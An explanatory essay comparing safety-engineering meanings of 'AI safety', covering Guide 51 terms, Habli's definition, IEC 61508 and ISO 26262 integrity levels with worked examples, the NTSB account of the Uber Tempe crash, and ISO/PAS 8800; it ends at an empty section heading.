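# What "AI safety" means in functional safety and system safety engineering

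## What safety engineers mean by "safe"

In engineering, safety means freedom from risks of harm that society does not accept. Engineers who design cars, aircraft, medical devices and industrial plant have worked with that idea for decades, and two overlapping disciplines have developed from it. Functional safety covers the part of safety that depends on electrical, electronic or programmable systems working correctly, such as the controller that applies a train's brakes. System safety treats safety as a property of a whole system, including the people who run it, the organisations that employ them and the rules they work under. The best-known international standards are IEC 61508, for functional safety in general, and ISO 26262, its adaptation for road vehicles. *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) notes that compliance with such standards often serves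 as evidence that a company has met its legal obligations.

"AI safety" is a newer phrase, and many people who use it come from outside safety engineering. They may mean keeping a chatbot from insulting its users, or preventing a machine from causing human extinction. The two vocabularies now conflict because manufacturers are putting machine-learning software into cars and hospital equipment, and AI companies have begun to borrow methods from safety engineering.

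### Harm, hazard and risk

Safety engineers' nearest thing to a common dictionary is ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), usually called Guide 51. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC wrote it for the committees that draft safety standards. Its terms are easiest to follow when applied to a single machine, such as a press in a metal workshop. An operator places each blank sheet of steel in the press by hand, and a heavy ram comes down and stamps it into shape.

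| Term | Meaning | On the press |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment | A crushed hand |
| Hazard | A potential source of harm | The moving ram |
| Hazardous situation | A circumstance that exposes people, property or the environment to a hazard | The operator's hand is under the ram |
| Hazardous event | An event that can cause harm | The ram comes down while the hand is there |
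| Risk | The combination of how probable a harm is and how severe it is | How often such presses crush hands, and how badly |
| Tolerable risk | The level of risk that society accepts in a given context | The rate of such injuries that people now put up with from presses |

A hazard can hurt people only if they are exposed to it. The same press in a locked, empty room still has a dangerous ram, but the risk is close to nil. ISO/IEC therefore make the probability of harm depend on people's exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the chance of avoiding or limiting the harm.

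Some invented figures show how these combine. Suppose the operator reaches under the ram 100,000 times a year, the ram drops unexpectedly once in ten million reaches, and the operator pulls the hand clear half the time. Multiplying these gives 0.005 crushed hands a year, or one every 200 years. The owner of a single press may never see an accident and will probably think the machine is fine. A country with 20,000 such presses will have about 100 crushed hands a year.

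Each factor also has a remedy. A sliding tray that carries the blank into place cuts exposure, a better clutch makes the unexpected drop rarer, and a slower ram gives more time to escape. ISO/IEC put remedies in a fixed order of priority. Designers should first try to remove the hazard or reduce the risk through the design itself, as the tray does. Guards and protective devices come next, such as a cage around the ram with a switch that stops the press when the cage opens. Warnings and instructions come last. Remedies are ranked this way because protective features built into the machine's basic design tend to keep working, whereas guards fail or people defeat them, and users do not always follow instructions.

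An operator on piece rates may wedge the guard cage open with a block of wood to work faster. The manufacturer didn't intend this, but anyone who has spent time in a workshop could predict it. The guide calls such behavior "reasonably foreseeable misuse". Designers have to allow for it, as well as for the fitter who reaches in to clear a jam and whoever scraps the machine.

Some risk remains after all this, and Guide 51 allows for it by defining safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable. ISO/IEC warn that the public tends to hear "safe" as protection from every hazard, and they advise writers of standards to avoid the word where it adds nothing, such as by writing "protective helmet" rather than "safety helmet". They also call for the tolerable level to be reviewed when advances in technology or knowledge make further reductions in risk affordable. An unchanged press that counted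 as safe thirty years ago can therefore stop counting as safe once a light beam that halts the ram is cheap enough.

### Habli's definition of AI safety

Ibrahim Habli, a safety engineer at the University of York, applied this vocabulary to AI. *On the Meaning of AI Safety* (Habli, 2024) defines AI safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI". The first edition of ISO/IEC Guide 51 already had "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm", taken from a 1986 guide, and the current edition treats "acceptable" and "tolerable" as synonyms. Habli's contribution is his explanation of the definition's terms.

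"Use" means the algorithm at work in its technical, physical and social setting. That setting includes the other software and hardware around it, the physical surroundings, the people who rely on its output, and pressures such as a hospital's wish to cover staff shortages with technology. Suppose the switch on the press's cage is replaced with a camera and a neural network trained to spot hands, and the network is right in 999 frames out of 1,000. That figure alone does not show whether the press is safe. Safety also depends on how long the ram takes to stop, whether the network was trained on pictures of gloved hands, whether oil mist clouds the lens, and whether operators who trust the camera now reach in sooner than they used to. The answer may be different for the same network on a machine with a slower ram.

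It follows that safety belongs to a system in a context, never to a model alone. On this view, "this model is safe" is an incomplete claim, as "this motor is safe" would be. The rule is hard to apply to general-purpose AI. Habli observes that its developers often avoid naming a purpose or context, while the companies that deploy it often lack the access to the model and its data needed to estimate the likelihood of harm. For a narrow system, an engineer can state a hazard, such as misreading a "slow down" sign in fog, and begin the analysis there. The rule also has a drawback, because nobody can analyse in advance every setting in which people will use a general-purpose model, and some of its traits, such as knowledge of how to make a weapon, are present in all of them. Examining the model by itself is therefore useful, though in Habli's terms it is only part of a safety assessment.

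"Caused" is equally broad. Habli counts both direct harm, which a network that steers a car can cause, and indirect harm, which a network can cause by suggesting a diagnosis to a doctor who makes the final decision. If the camera on the press only lit a warning lamp and left the operator to decide, it would still be among the causes of any harm, as would the people who collected the training pictures. Engineers need to trace causes forwards to anticipate harm, and backwards to explain an accident and hold someone responsible, and the opacity of deep learning makes both harder.

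Habli asks to whom a risk is unacceptable, and given what other considerations. The owner of the press gains from faster work while the operator risks a hand, so they may disagree. Habli therefore wants the people at risk, or representatives they trust such as regulators, to take part in the decision. In a workshop talk that appears in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), Missy Cummings, an engineer at George Mason University, distinguished risk, which one defines and measures, from safety, which is a social agreement about how much risk to accept. Habli doubts that measurement can be separated so neatly from judgement, because an estimate of risk depends on judgements about the quality of the training data and how people will behave, which are hard to quantify. Decades of accident records reduce that uncertainty for the press. A new AI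 product has no such records, so Habli's view seems to describe it better than Cummings's.

Engineers can rarely be certain that a system is free from unacceptable risk, so they state how confident they are and why, often in a safety case, which is a structured argument backed by evidence.

Safety engineers still debate the definition. Fearnley and Habli call it dominant, especially in industry, but not the only one, and SafeComp's accepted papers for 2024 include Philip Koopman and William Widen's "Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles". Standards also differ over which harms count. According to AENOR, a Spanish company that certifies products and sells standards, the machinery standard ISO 12100 covers injury to people but not damage to property, domestic animals or the environment.

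### Reliability and security

Reliability is the ability to keep doing a required job without failing. A press with no guard may stamp ten million parts without a stoppage, which makes it extremely reliable but still unsafe. Another press may break down every week and still be fairly safe, because it always stops with the ram up and the power off. Safety depends more on reliability where stopping is itself dangerous, as in an aircraft, which can't be safely switched off in flight.

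Reliability also matters to safety in protective devices. If the switch on the cage sticks, the guard is useless. Functional safety standards therefore use "integrity levels" to grade how reliable such a device must be. ISO/IEC similarly distinguish quality from safety but accept that a standard may need quality requirements so that products consistently meet the safety requirements.

Accuracy scores for AI systems are closer to reliability figures than to safety figures. The camera that is right in 999 frames out of 1,000 might make all its mistakes on dark gloves, in which case the one night-shift operator who wears them bears nearly all the risk. Habli complains that the research literature focuses on overall performance and neglects this kind of detail.

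Habli distinguishes security from safety by intent. Unintended harm is a safety accident or incident, while harm caused intentionally and maliciously is a security event. It is a safety matter if the ram falls because a relay has worn out, and a security matter if a dismissed employee reprograms the controller to drop it. The operator with the block of wood acts deliberately but means no harm, so that case is also a safety matter. The test requires malice as well as intent because a surgeon intends to cut the patient, but does so for the patient's good. The hand under the ram suffers the same injury whatever the cause, which is one reason engineers increasingly analyse safety and security together. Some languages use one word for both, such as *anquan* in Chinese. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026) proposes clearer terms for Chinese computer science and engineering.

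On 14 February 2025, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute, which it had set up to test advanced models, the AI Security Institute. The press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, lists chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as the institute's concerns, and rules out a focus on bias or freedom of speech. By Habli's test, nearly everything on that list is security, because a person intends the harm, so the new name describes the institute's work better. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that its focus had been on security from the start.

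Ten days later Kyle (2025), the technology secretary, wrote to the chair of the House of Commons science committee that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious users. Risks from the models fit less well, because harm that no human intends falls under safety. It could count as security only if we accepted that a model can have malicious intentions of its own, and Habli's test was not designed to decide whether it can.

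### Two other meanings of "AI safety"

Outside engineering, "AI safety" most often means either that a chatbot refuses dangerous requests and avoids abuse, or that catastrophe is prevented. As an example of the first meaning, Fearnley and Habli cite a proposal by Zeng and colleagues (2024) that safety benchmarks, the standard tests for AI models, should include offensive language, hate speech and sexual content. For the second, they quote Ahmed and colleagues (2024), who found that people working on AI safety were generally concerned with preventing catastrophic long-term events that machine learning might set off. Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, illustrates the difference between conventional safety and catastrophe prevention with two American documents. The White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights follows conventional safety science and aims to keep risks within an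 acceptable limit in ordinary operation. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that the governor vetoed, dealt with mass casualties and very large financial losses. A model could satisfy either document and fail the other. Wang calls "AI safety" a boundary object, a term loose enough that different communities can work together under it without agreeing on a definition. That looseness helps governments that need a declaration everyone can sign, but it is much less help to an engineer who has to decide whether a machine may run.

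### Who the safety engineers are

Safety engineers work for manufacturers, certification bodies, regulators, research institutes and universities, and many move between them. Their main European conference is SafeComp, the International Conference on Computer Safety, Reliability and Security, which began in 1979 and held its 45th edition in Valencia in September 2026. Its session chairs came from universities, Siemens, the sensor maker SICK, the medical-device maker Dräger and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA.

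Going by the titles in SafeComp's *Conference Scientific Program*, about half of the 23 papers in the main track involve AI or machine learning. Many are about making a learned component predictable enough to check. One examines whether graphics chips run safety-critical AI workloads with dependable timing. Another concerns proof that an AI system covers its operational design domain, the range of conditions it is intended for. A third describes a "safety cage" around AI-based satellite positioning. Two papers treat AI as a tool for the engineers' own work. One uses generative AI to extract requirements from safety standards, and the other uses machine learning to decide which software tests to run first.

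The programme also covered foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as chatbots. Florian Geissler and colleagues presented measures against obscure hazardous failures in systems built on these models. A keynote from Amazon Robotics proposed a single framework for safety, security and AI assurance in machines that move. No title in the main programme mentions extinction, alignment or loss of control.

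Newer topics tend to appear in the workshops held the day before the conference. WAISE, the Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering, reached its ninth edition in 2026. In 2024 its organisers listed themes including safe AI architectures, the safety of machine learning, the use of language models in engineering safety-critical systems, and standards. ORCAS's *Objectives and Scope* describes a workshop, new in 2026, on overreliance on AI, which can erode people's expertise and their ability to intervene even when the AI is working within its limits. SafeComp's *DAIES Workshop Tentative Program*, for a workshop on AI in embedded systems, lists a paper by Shaun Feakins, Habli and colleagues on the functional safety of language models in cars.

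The Safety-Critical Systems Club in Britain runs a symposium, publishes its proceedings and has an online journal. York has two centres: SAINTS, which trains doctoral students in the safety of AI-enabled autonomous systems, and the Centre for Assuring Autonomy, a partnership with the Lloyd's Register Foundation. The AI-SS workshop, first held in 2026, was intended to bring researchers in dependable computing together with AI researchers.

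Much of the blunter discussion takes place on the System Safety mailing list, hosted at Bielefeld University. In August 2024 a member complained that AI companies were ignoring fifty years of work on safety-critical systems. Peter Ladkin, a veteran of the standards committees, replied in *Stuart Russell on AI Safety ... "I don't know"* (2024) that engineering firms were also putting AI into safety-related systems, and that carmakers had been doing so for almost two decades. He also criticised the list's own profession, saying that colleagues with little background in computer science were lecturing on AI at functional safety conferences, and that only one or perhaps two of the people he knew who were writing the new standards on AI and functional safety had previously worked with any AI technology.

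## Functional safety and integrity levels

A switch that stops a press when its cage opens is a simple example of functional safety. IEC 61508 applies to such protective devices when they contain electrical, electronic or programmable components. The standard has seven parts, including one on hardware and one on software, and committees in particular industries have written their own standards based on it.

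The current edition dates from 2010. Voting on the final text of the third edition's general and software parts closed on 13 November 2026, according to IEC (2026). The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* puts publication in early 2027. The draft of the new general part, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), keeps the basic scheme unchanged.

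### The steps of IEC 61508

Suppose a chemical plant makes resin in a closed vessel. The reaction gives off heat, cold water in a jacket around the vessel carries it away, and an ordinary controller keeps the temperature steady. If the water stops, the mixture can heat itself faster and faster until the vessel bursts.

Engineers first define the boundary of the system they have to make safe, which IEC 61508 calls the equipment under control. Here it is the vessel with its pipes, pump and heater. Next, in a hazard and risk analysis, they list the ways the vessel could burst, such as a failed pump, a blocked pipe or an operator who adds too much of an ingredient, and estimate how often each would happen and how many people it would hurt. IEC 61508 also requires them to consider sabotage in this analysis, but leaves the detailed defences against it to security standards.

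Where ordinary control is not enough, the engineers specify a safety function in exact terms. For example, if the temperature passes 150°C, the system must close the feed valve and open the emergency cooling valve within five seconds. These actions are meant to bring the vessel to a safe state, with no more ingredients going in and the mixture cold. HSE, the British workplace safety regulator, distinguishes passive protective actions, such as cutting the power, from active ones, such as injecting a chemical that stops the reaction. Active protection is harder to guarantee because it needs electricity, pumps and a supply of the chemical at the moment of the emergency, and all of these then count as part of the safety system.

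The engineers next set a target for how dependable the function must be and divide the work among several devices. For example, a mechanical relief valve may provide some of the protection, so the electronics have to provide less. The engineers then build the system, install it, and validate it against the safety requirements.

IEC 61508 organises all this as a life cycle that continues through operation, repair and modification until the plant is decommissioned. The later stages matter because a technician who raises the trip temperature to stop nuisance shutdowns can make a well-designed safety function ineffective. Anyone proposing such a change must therefore assess its effect on safety and repeat any earlier steps involved.

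People other than the designers also have to judge the result. At the lowest integrity level, the assessor can be a colleague who did not work on the system, while at the highest it must be a separate organisation. The draft third edition also sets minimum levels of independence for verification and validation. The company must show that it has met every relevant requirement, and IEC mentions a safety case as one way to do this.

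### The four levels and their numbers

A safety integrity level, or SIL, is one of four grades of dependability, with SIL 4 the strictest. A vessel's emergency shutdown may sit idle for years, so engineers assess how likely it is to fail when needed. A switch on a press acts hundreds of times a day, so they count its dangerous failures per hour. HSE puts the dividing line between the two measures at one demand a year.

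| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Factor by which it cuts the risk | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10 to 100 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 100 to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 to 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Engineers Ireland's *Safety integrity levels* lists the probabilities of failure alongside the risk-reduction factor, which is one divided by the probability of failure. The hourly figures are 10,000 times smaller than the on-demand figures, and 10,000 is roughly the number of hours in a year.

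At SIL 4, a device in constant use may fail dangerously about once every 11,000 to 114,000 years. But small rates add up across a country. If a country has 20,000 presses that each run for 2,000 hours a year, their guard switches will fail dangerously a total of 40 to 400 times a year at SIL 1, and 0.4 to 4 times a year at SIL 3.

The IEC does not allow a failure target below the SIL 4 range for a single safety system, because it considers the bottom of that range the limit of what fairly complex systems can now achieve.

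The resin plant shows how engineers arrive at a level. Suppose the analysis finds that the cooling will fail, and call on the emergency shutdown, once every two years, or 0.5 times a year. The company and its regulator will tolerate one burst vessel in 10,000 years, or 10⁻⁴ a year. The vessel bursts whenever there is a demand and the shutdown fails, so:

0.5 × probability of failure on demand = 10⁻⁴

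The probability of failure on demand can therefore be at most 2 × 10⁻⁴, or one failure in 5,000 demands, which falls within SIL 3. IEC 61508 does not specify the tolerable accident rate. It gives example methods for determining the required SIL but does not require any of them.

The company might prefer to buy a cheaper SIL 2 system and add an alarm that tells an operator to cool the vessel by hand. HSE gives one failure in ten as a typical figure for an operator responding to an alarm. Only 0.05 demands a year would then reach the automatic shutdown, which could fail once in 500 demands, a rate within SIL 2, and still meet the target. This calculation holds only if the alarm and the shutdown fail independently. If both rely on the same thermometer, one broken thermometer disables both, and multiplying the two probabilities underestimates the chance that both fail.

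HSE's guidance also prevents a company from making the target easier by claiming that the ordinary temperature controller almost never fails. The company can't claim a rate lower than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, or about eleven years, unless it treats the controller as a safety system.

### Random and systematic failures

Random hardware failures include perished seals and cracked solder joints. Nobody can predict which valve will stick next, but records from thousands of similar valves give a failure rate that engineers can use in calculations.

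Suppose the shutdown system in the resin plant, from thermometer to valve, develops a hidden dangerous fault once in 500 years on average, or 0.002 times a year. Technicians find such faults only when they test the system. A fault that appears between two tests stays hidden for half the interval on average, so the probability that the system is broken when the plant needs it is about 0.002 multiplied by half the interval in years. A yearly test gives 10⁻³, which just misses SIL 3. Testing about every ten weeks gives the required 2 × 10⁻⁴. Electronics that check themselves can detect faults even sooner, and a second valve in the same pipe gives protection if the first one sticks.

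A systematic failure comes from a mistake in specification, design or manufacture. If an engineer specifies the wrong trip temperature, every copy of the shutdown system, including any replacement, will have the same mistake, and more frequent maintenance won't correct it.

Software has only systematic failures because it does not wear out. A program that gives a wrong output for a certain input and internal state would have given the same output on the day it was written. If the chip it runs on fails at random and corrupts it, that is a hardware failure. Software failures can still look random to users because the conditions that trigger them occur at irregular times. Some engineers use this apparent randomness to estimate failure rates from testing, which raises the separate problem of how much testing is enough.

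Duplication is also less useful against systematic failures. If two computers run the same program, a bug in it will affect both. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018) gives a similar example in hardware, a system that compares two temperature sensors and goes to a safe state if they differ by 5°C or more. If both sensors drift in the same direction, the comparison does not detect the error. Engineers therefore sometimes use different designs for the two channels, although two teams working from the same faulty specification can still make the same mistake.

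Because nobody can calculate a rate for such mistakes, IEC 61508 prescribes ways to avoid and catch them. The draft of its software part, IEC (2025), covers written safety requirements, the choice of programming language and tools, tests of modules individually and together, and control of later changes. Tables recommend techniques for each stage, and the recommendations become stronger as the SIL rises.

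A component developed in this way receives a "systematic capability" grade from SC 1 to SC 4, a measure of confidence that its design is good enough for a function at the corresponding SIL. The SIL itself applies to the whole safety function, so HSE warns that the buyer of a sensor advertised as "SIL 3" still has to confirm that the complete function reaches its target.

### ISO 26262 and cars

ISO 26262 covers road vehicles except mopeds, and defines functional safety as the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical or electronic systems. A brake controller that does not respond to the pedal is malfunctioning. The standard does not cover how well the brakes perform when everything works as designed. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2026), the draft of a new edition, states this explicitly in its scope.

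Engineers who use ISO 26262 start by rating each hazard on three scales, rather than from a tolerable number of accidents a year. Severity is how badly people could be hurt, exposure is how much of the time a car is in a situation where the malfunction would be dangerous, and controllability is how likely the driver or others nearby are to avoid the harm.

| Score | Severity | Exposure | Controllability |
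|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Light or moderate injuries | Very rare situations | At least 99% of drivers could avoid harm |
| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | Less than 1% of driving time | At least 90% could |
| 3 | Fatal injuries, or survival uncertain | 1% to 10% of driving time | Fewer than 90% could |
| 4 | Not used | More than 10% of driving time | Not used |

The three scores together determine the automotive safety integrity level, or ASIL. The standard uses a lookup table, but adding the scores gives the same result. A total of 10 means ASIL D, the strictest level; 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. Lower totals require only ordinary quality management. Each scale also has a zero, for cases such as a malfunction that injures nobody, and a zero on any scale means no ASIL applies.

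Becker, Brewer and colleagues applied this process for the US Department of Transportation in *Functional Safety Considerations for Foundational Steering Systems*. One of their hazards is a car moving sideways without being steered, for instance because a sensor reads the driver's effort on the wheel in the wrong direction. On a fast road, an illustrative rating would be 3 for severity, 4 for exposure, since cars spend much of their time on such roads, and 3 for controllability, since the driver has a fraction of a second to react. These ratings add up to 10, which corresponds to ASIL D. The same fault at walking pace in a car park might score 1, 3 and 1, which needs no ASIL. The engineers must design for the worse case, so they turn it into a safety goal, such as that the steering must not move the wheels without a command, and derive detailed requirements from that goal.

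The rating also depends on the rest of the car. In a car with electric power steering, a steering column joins the steering wheel to the road wheels. If the motor cuts out, the steering becomes heavy but most drivers can still steer, so controllability might score 1 and the total would be 8, or ASIL B. Some steer-by-wire cars have no column, and the driver's commands travel only as electrical signals. If that system fails, the driver can't steer, and the total goes back to 10.

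Becker and colleagues treat a driver who is watching the road separately from one who has stopped paying attention while the car steers itself. A fault that the attentive driver could easily correct may be uncontrollable for the inattentive one.

People can disagree about these scores, and a one-point difference on any scale changes the ASIL by one letter. Van Eikema Hommes (2016), in *Assessment of Safety Standards for Automotive Electronic Control Systems*, suggested experiments to collect better data on exposure and controllability, and a precise definition of "unreasonable risk". ISO 26262 already provides for expert riders to judge controllability on real motorcycles.

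The ASIL determines how strict the development methods must be. It also sets targets for the rate of random hardware failures that could violate the safety goal, which are below 10⁻⁸ per hour for ASIL D and below 10⁻⁷ per hour for ASIL B and C. Designers may split a demanding requirement between two sufficiently independent parts, such as two ASIL B computers that together meet an ASIL D goal. Under ISO's rules, the split does not relax the hardware targets, and the independent reviews stay at the level of the original goal.

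The 2018 edition of ISO 26262 is still current. The third edition is in draft, and a twelve-week ballot on its part about supporting processes, such as configuration management, opened on 14 October 2026. In *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024), the certification company UL forecast a release in 2027 and listed AI among the topics the new edition needed to cover.

### The dispute over SILs for software

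A SIL 3 shutdown function must fail on fewer than one in 1,000 demands. Engineers can support that figure for the valve with failure records and a test schedule, but for the software that commands the valve they usually have only a record of the development methods they followed. No calculation derives a failure probability of one in 1,000 from code reviews, a restricted programming language and module tests, or shows that the stricter SIL 4 methods make software ten times less likely to fail. Two teams could follow the same methods with equal care while one of them worked from a specification with a trip temperature that was too high. If nobody noticed the error, that team's software would receive the same integrity level as the other team's but would fail to trip every time the vessel reached its true temperature limit.

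The objection applies to cars as well. Van Eikema Hommes (2012), in *Review and Assessment of the ISO 26262 Draft Road Vehicle*, complained that the standard substituted good software engineering practice for software safety, but acknowledged that other industries' standards did the same. Good practice helps a team build what the specification describes, but the result can still be dangerous if the specification itself is unsafe.

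IEC concedes much of this, including that the probability of systematic failures cannot in general be quantified. But it allows a company that has met all the standard's requirements to treat the numerical target as achieved, on the ground that the requirements come from practical experience and judgement in industry. There are good practical reasons for this rule. A plant needs one target for the whole shutdown function, hardware and software together, and its engineers need to know when they have done enough. It is also sensible to spend more effort on software whose failure would kill more people, even if nobody can say exactly how much the effort improves safety. The third edition also distinguishes more clearly between the SIL that a function requires and the systematic capability that its developers have achieved.

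This defence gives good reasons to use more careful development methods for dangerous software, but it does not make the 10⁻³ figure a measurement. The label "SIL 3 software" describes how the program was developed, and only indirectly how often it will fail.

In the 2016 report, Van Eikema Hommes pointed to an alternative in DO-178C, the aviation industry's software guidance. For software, or wherever valid failure probabilities are missing, engineers could set the level of care by the severity of the possible harm alone. They would avoid relying on a probability nobody can check, but they would have to take as much care with a program that could kill someone in a rare situation as with one that could do so every day.

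### What the scheme assumes

The IEC's appeal to experience is strongest for software that people wrote line by line from a specification, because the experience came from software of that kind. Developers of a neural network instead choose a general structure and supply large numbers of examples, and an automatic procedure adjusts millions of internal numbers, called weights, until the outputs mostly match the examples.

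The scheme assumes that engineers can write a complete specification. For the resin plant, the specification gives a temperature and a time, and a tester can check whether the program obeys it. Nobody can write the equivalent for a network that finds pedestrians in camera pictures. "Detect every pedestrian" does not explain what a pedestrian looks like from behind, under an umbrella or half hidden by a van. The developers supply labelled pictures instead, so any kind of pedestrian missing from the pictures is also missing from the specification. IET's *Artificial intelligence and functional safety*, a summary from the British engineering institution, says that AI software is too complex for detailed requirements and that nobody can accurately define the environment from which it learns. Without those requirements, engineers have much less to verify the network against.

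It also assumes that engineers can trace each requirement to the code that implements it, and from there to a test. One common measure of testing is branch coverage, which ISO defines as the percentage of a program's branches that run during a test. In ordinary software, each branch is a decision that a programmer wrote, so a branch that has never run is a gap in the testing. The code that runs a neural network is mostly a short routine of multiplication and addition, so a test on a single photograph may reach almost complete coverage yet reveal almost nothing about the weights, which determine what the network detects.

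In *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, Ladkin (2024) argues that the techniques in IEC 61508 cannot handle "black box" software, whose internal workings are not open to analysis, and notes that statistical evaluation remains controversial for safety-related software. He does not extend this argument to all AI, since engineers can mostly use the usual methods to check older systems built from explicit logical rules.

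Neural networks are also harder to repair than conventional programs. A programmer can fix a conventional program that misreads a sensor by finding and correcting the line responsible. If a network misses people under umbrellas, its developers usually retrain it with more pictures of umbrellas, which can alter weights throughout the network and break something that used to work. According to IEC (2026), the third edition's software part adds requirements on regression testing, which means repeating earlier tests after a change. These tests would catch some of this damage, but only in situations that the earlier tests included. The draft general part applies to some AI software only together with extra requirements from a companion document.

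The remaining assumption is that the system has a known safe state, and reaching it depends on someone or something noticing the fault in time. A broken thermometer may give an impossible reading, and two computers may give different results. But when a neural network misses a pedestrian, the hardware is undamaged and the output looks ordinary, and a second copy of the network will give the same output. *Functional Safety*, a guide from the software company itemis, gives the similar example of a camera that misses an obstacle in low sun. It notes that carmakers have a separate standard, ISO 21448, for hazards in which nothing malfunctions.

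Even when the car detects a problem, it may not be able to reach a safe state immediately. The resin vessel can stay cold with its valves shut for as long as necessary, but a car in the fast lane of a motorway can't safely switch itself off. ISO 26262 allows for this with "emergency operation", a temporary mode that keeps the car safe until it reaches a safe state, such as being stopped on the hard shoulder. The car still has to detect the road and its surroundings to get there, so designers need to provide another means of perception in case the perception network is the part that fails.

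## AI components inside safety-critical systems

ISO 21448, published in 2022, is the automotive standard for hazards that arise while every part of a car works as its designers intended. It covers the "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF. Its central term is functional insufficiency, a shortfall in specification or performance that can cause harm. An automatic braking system has an insufficient specification if its designers never considered people walking along an unlit road. It has insufficient performance if they did consider them but the camera can't distinguish a dark coat from dark tarmac.

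An insufficiency can stay harmless for years until a "triggering condition", such as low sun or a wet road that reflects headlights, exposes it. Engineers who apply ISO 21448 sort driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. For known hazardous scenarios, they can redesign the system or restrict where people may use it. They also have to search for unknown hazardous scenarios through analysis, simulation and road testing until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

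### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's self-driving division killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car, a modified Volvo SUV, was driving itself at about 44 mph with an operator behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the car's data. The driving system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. Its radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, and the system tracked her until the car hit her.

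| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
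| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly ahead |

The software predicted where an object would go from its earlier positions and from a typical goal for its class, such as following the lane for a vehicle. Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the earlier positions, so it repeatedly treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a new object. Unknown objects had no assigned goal, so the software treated them as stationary. It could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk only if it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian, and it never classified the woman as one. According to the NTSB, the design did not account for jaywalking pedestrians.

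The braking rules made matters worse. Uber limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared, about three-quarters of what the car could manage on that road. By 1.2 seconds before impact, avoiding the woman would have required harder braking than the limit allowed. Uber worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, so in any such emergency the software held off braking for one second, without alerting the operator. After that second, braking within the limit still could not prevent a crash. The design allowed braking at the limit only when it could prevent a collision, so the software sounded an alarm and began a plan to slow down gently, and the car hit her at 39 mph.

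By a rough calculation, the car needed about 41 metres to stop from 44 mph within Uber's limits on how hard and how abruptly it could brake. At 44 mph it covers that distance in a little over two seconds, so it had to start braking at least that long before reaching the pedestrian. The radar had detected her about three and a half seconds before that point, and the system lost that time.

The crash involved both kinds of functional insufficiency: a shortfall in performance (the unstable classification) and shortfalls in specification (the missing provision for jaywalkers, the discarded positions and the one-second delay). The shortfalls in specification were ordinary design decisions that a reviewer could have questioned by reading the design, without knowing anything about machine learning. The crash is therefore better evidence of what happens when designers don't plan for an unreliable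 classifier than of any danger peculiar to neural networks.

Uber had also removed a backup by having the Volvo's own emergency braking switch off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two companies considered the systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for prioritising conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement with its own system active. The simulated car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three, although Volvo assumed ideal sensors.

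That left the operator as the main protection. She had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode, and while the car was moving that evening, she looked down towards where she had put her phone 34% of the time. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for weak risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and too little protection against "automation complacency", people's tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions and to brake as hard as its limit allowed even when braking could only soften a crash. It also made Volvo's braking available again.

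### ISO/PAS 8800

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), adapts ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI in cars. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which needs less agreement among countries than a full international standard, and ISO already lists it as due for revision. It covers safety-related AI in series-production road vehicles other than mopeds, with a focus on machine learning. This includes some AI that ISO 21448 does not cover, such as a network that tunes an engine, because ISO 21448 applies only where safety depends on a car's awareness of its surroundings.

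The scope names three ways in which an AI element can make a car behave dangerously. On a network that finds pedestrians in camera pictures, they might look like this:

| Problem | Example |
|---|---|
| Output insufficiency | The network runs exactly as designed but misses a man in a wheelchair |
| Systematic error | A programmer swaps the red and blue channels of the picture before it reaches the network |
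| Random hardware error | A stray particle flips a bit in the memory that holds one of the weights |

ISO adapts ISO 26262 to cover programming mistakes and flipped bits, which engineers had ways of handling long before neural networks. For output insufficiencies, it extends ISO 21448 and adds a causal model, which engineers use to trace a wrong output back to its origins. For example, if a network fails to recognise a man in a wheelchair, the training images may not include wheelchair users, or may label them wrongly. The network may also be too small to learn the difference between a wheelchair and a shopping trolley. Each cause needs a different remedy, and adding more images addresses only the first.

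### From a hazard to a dataset
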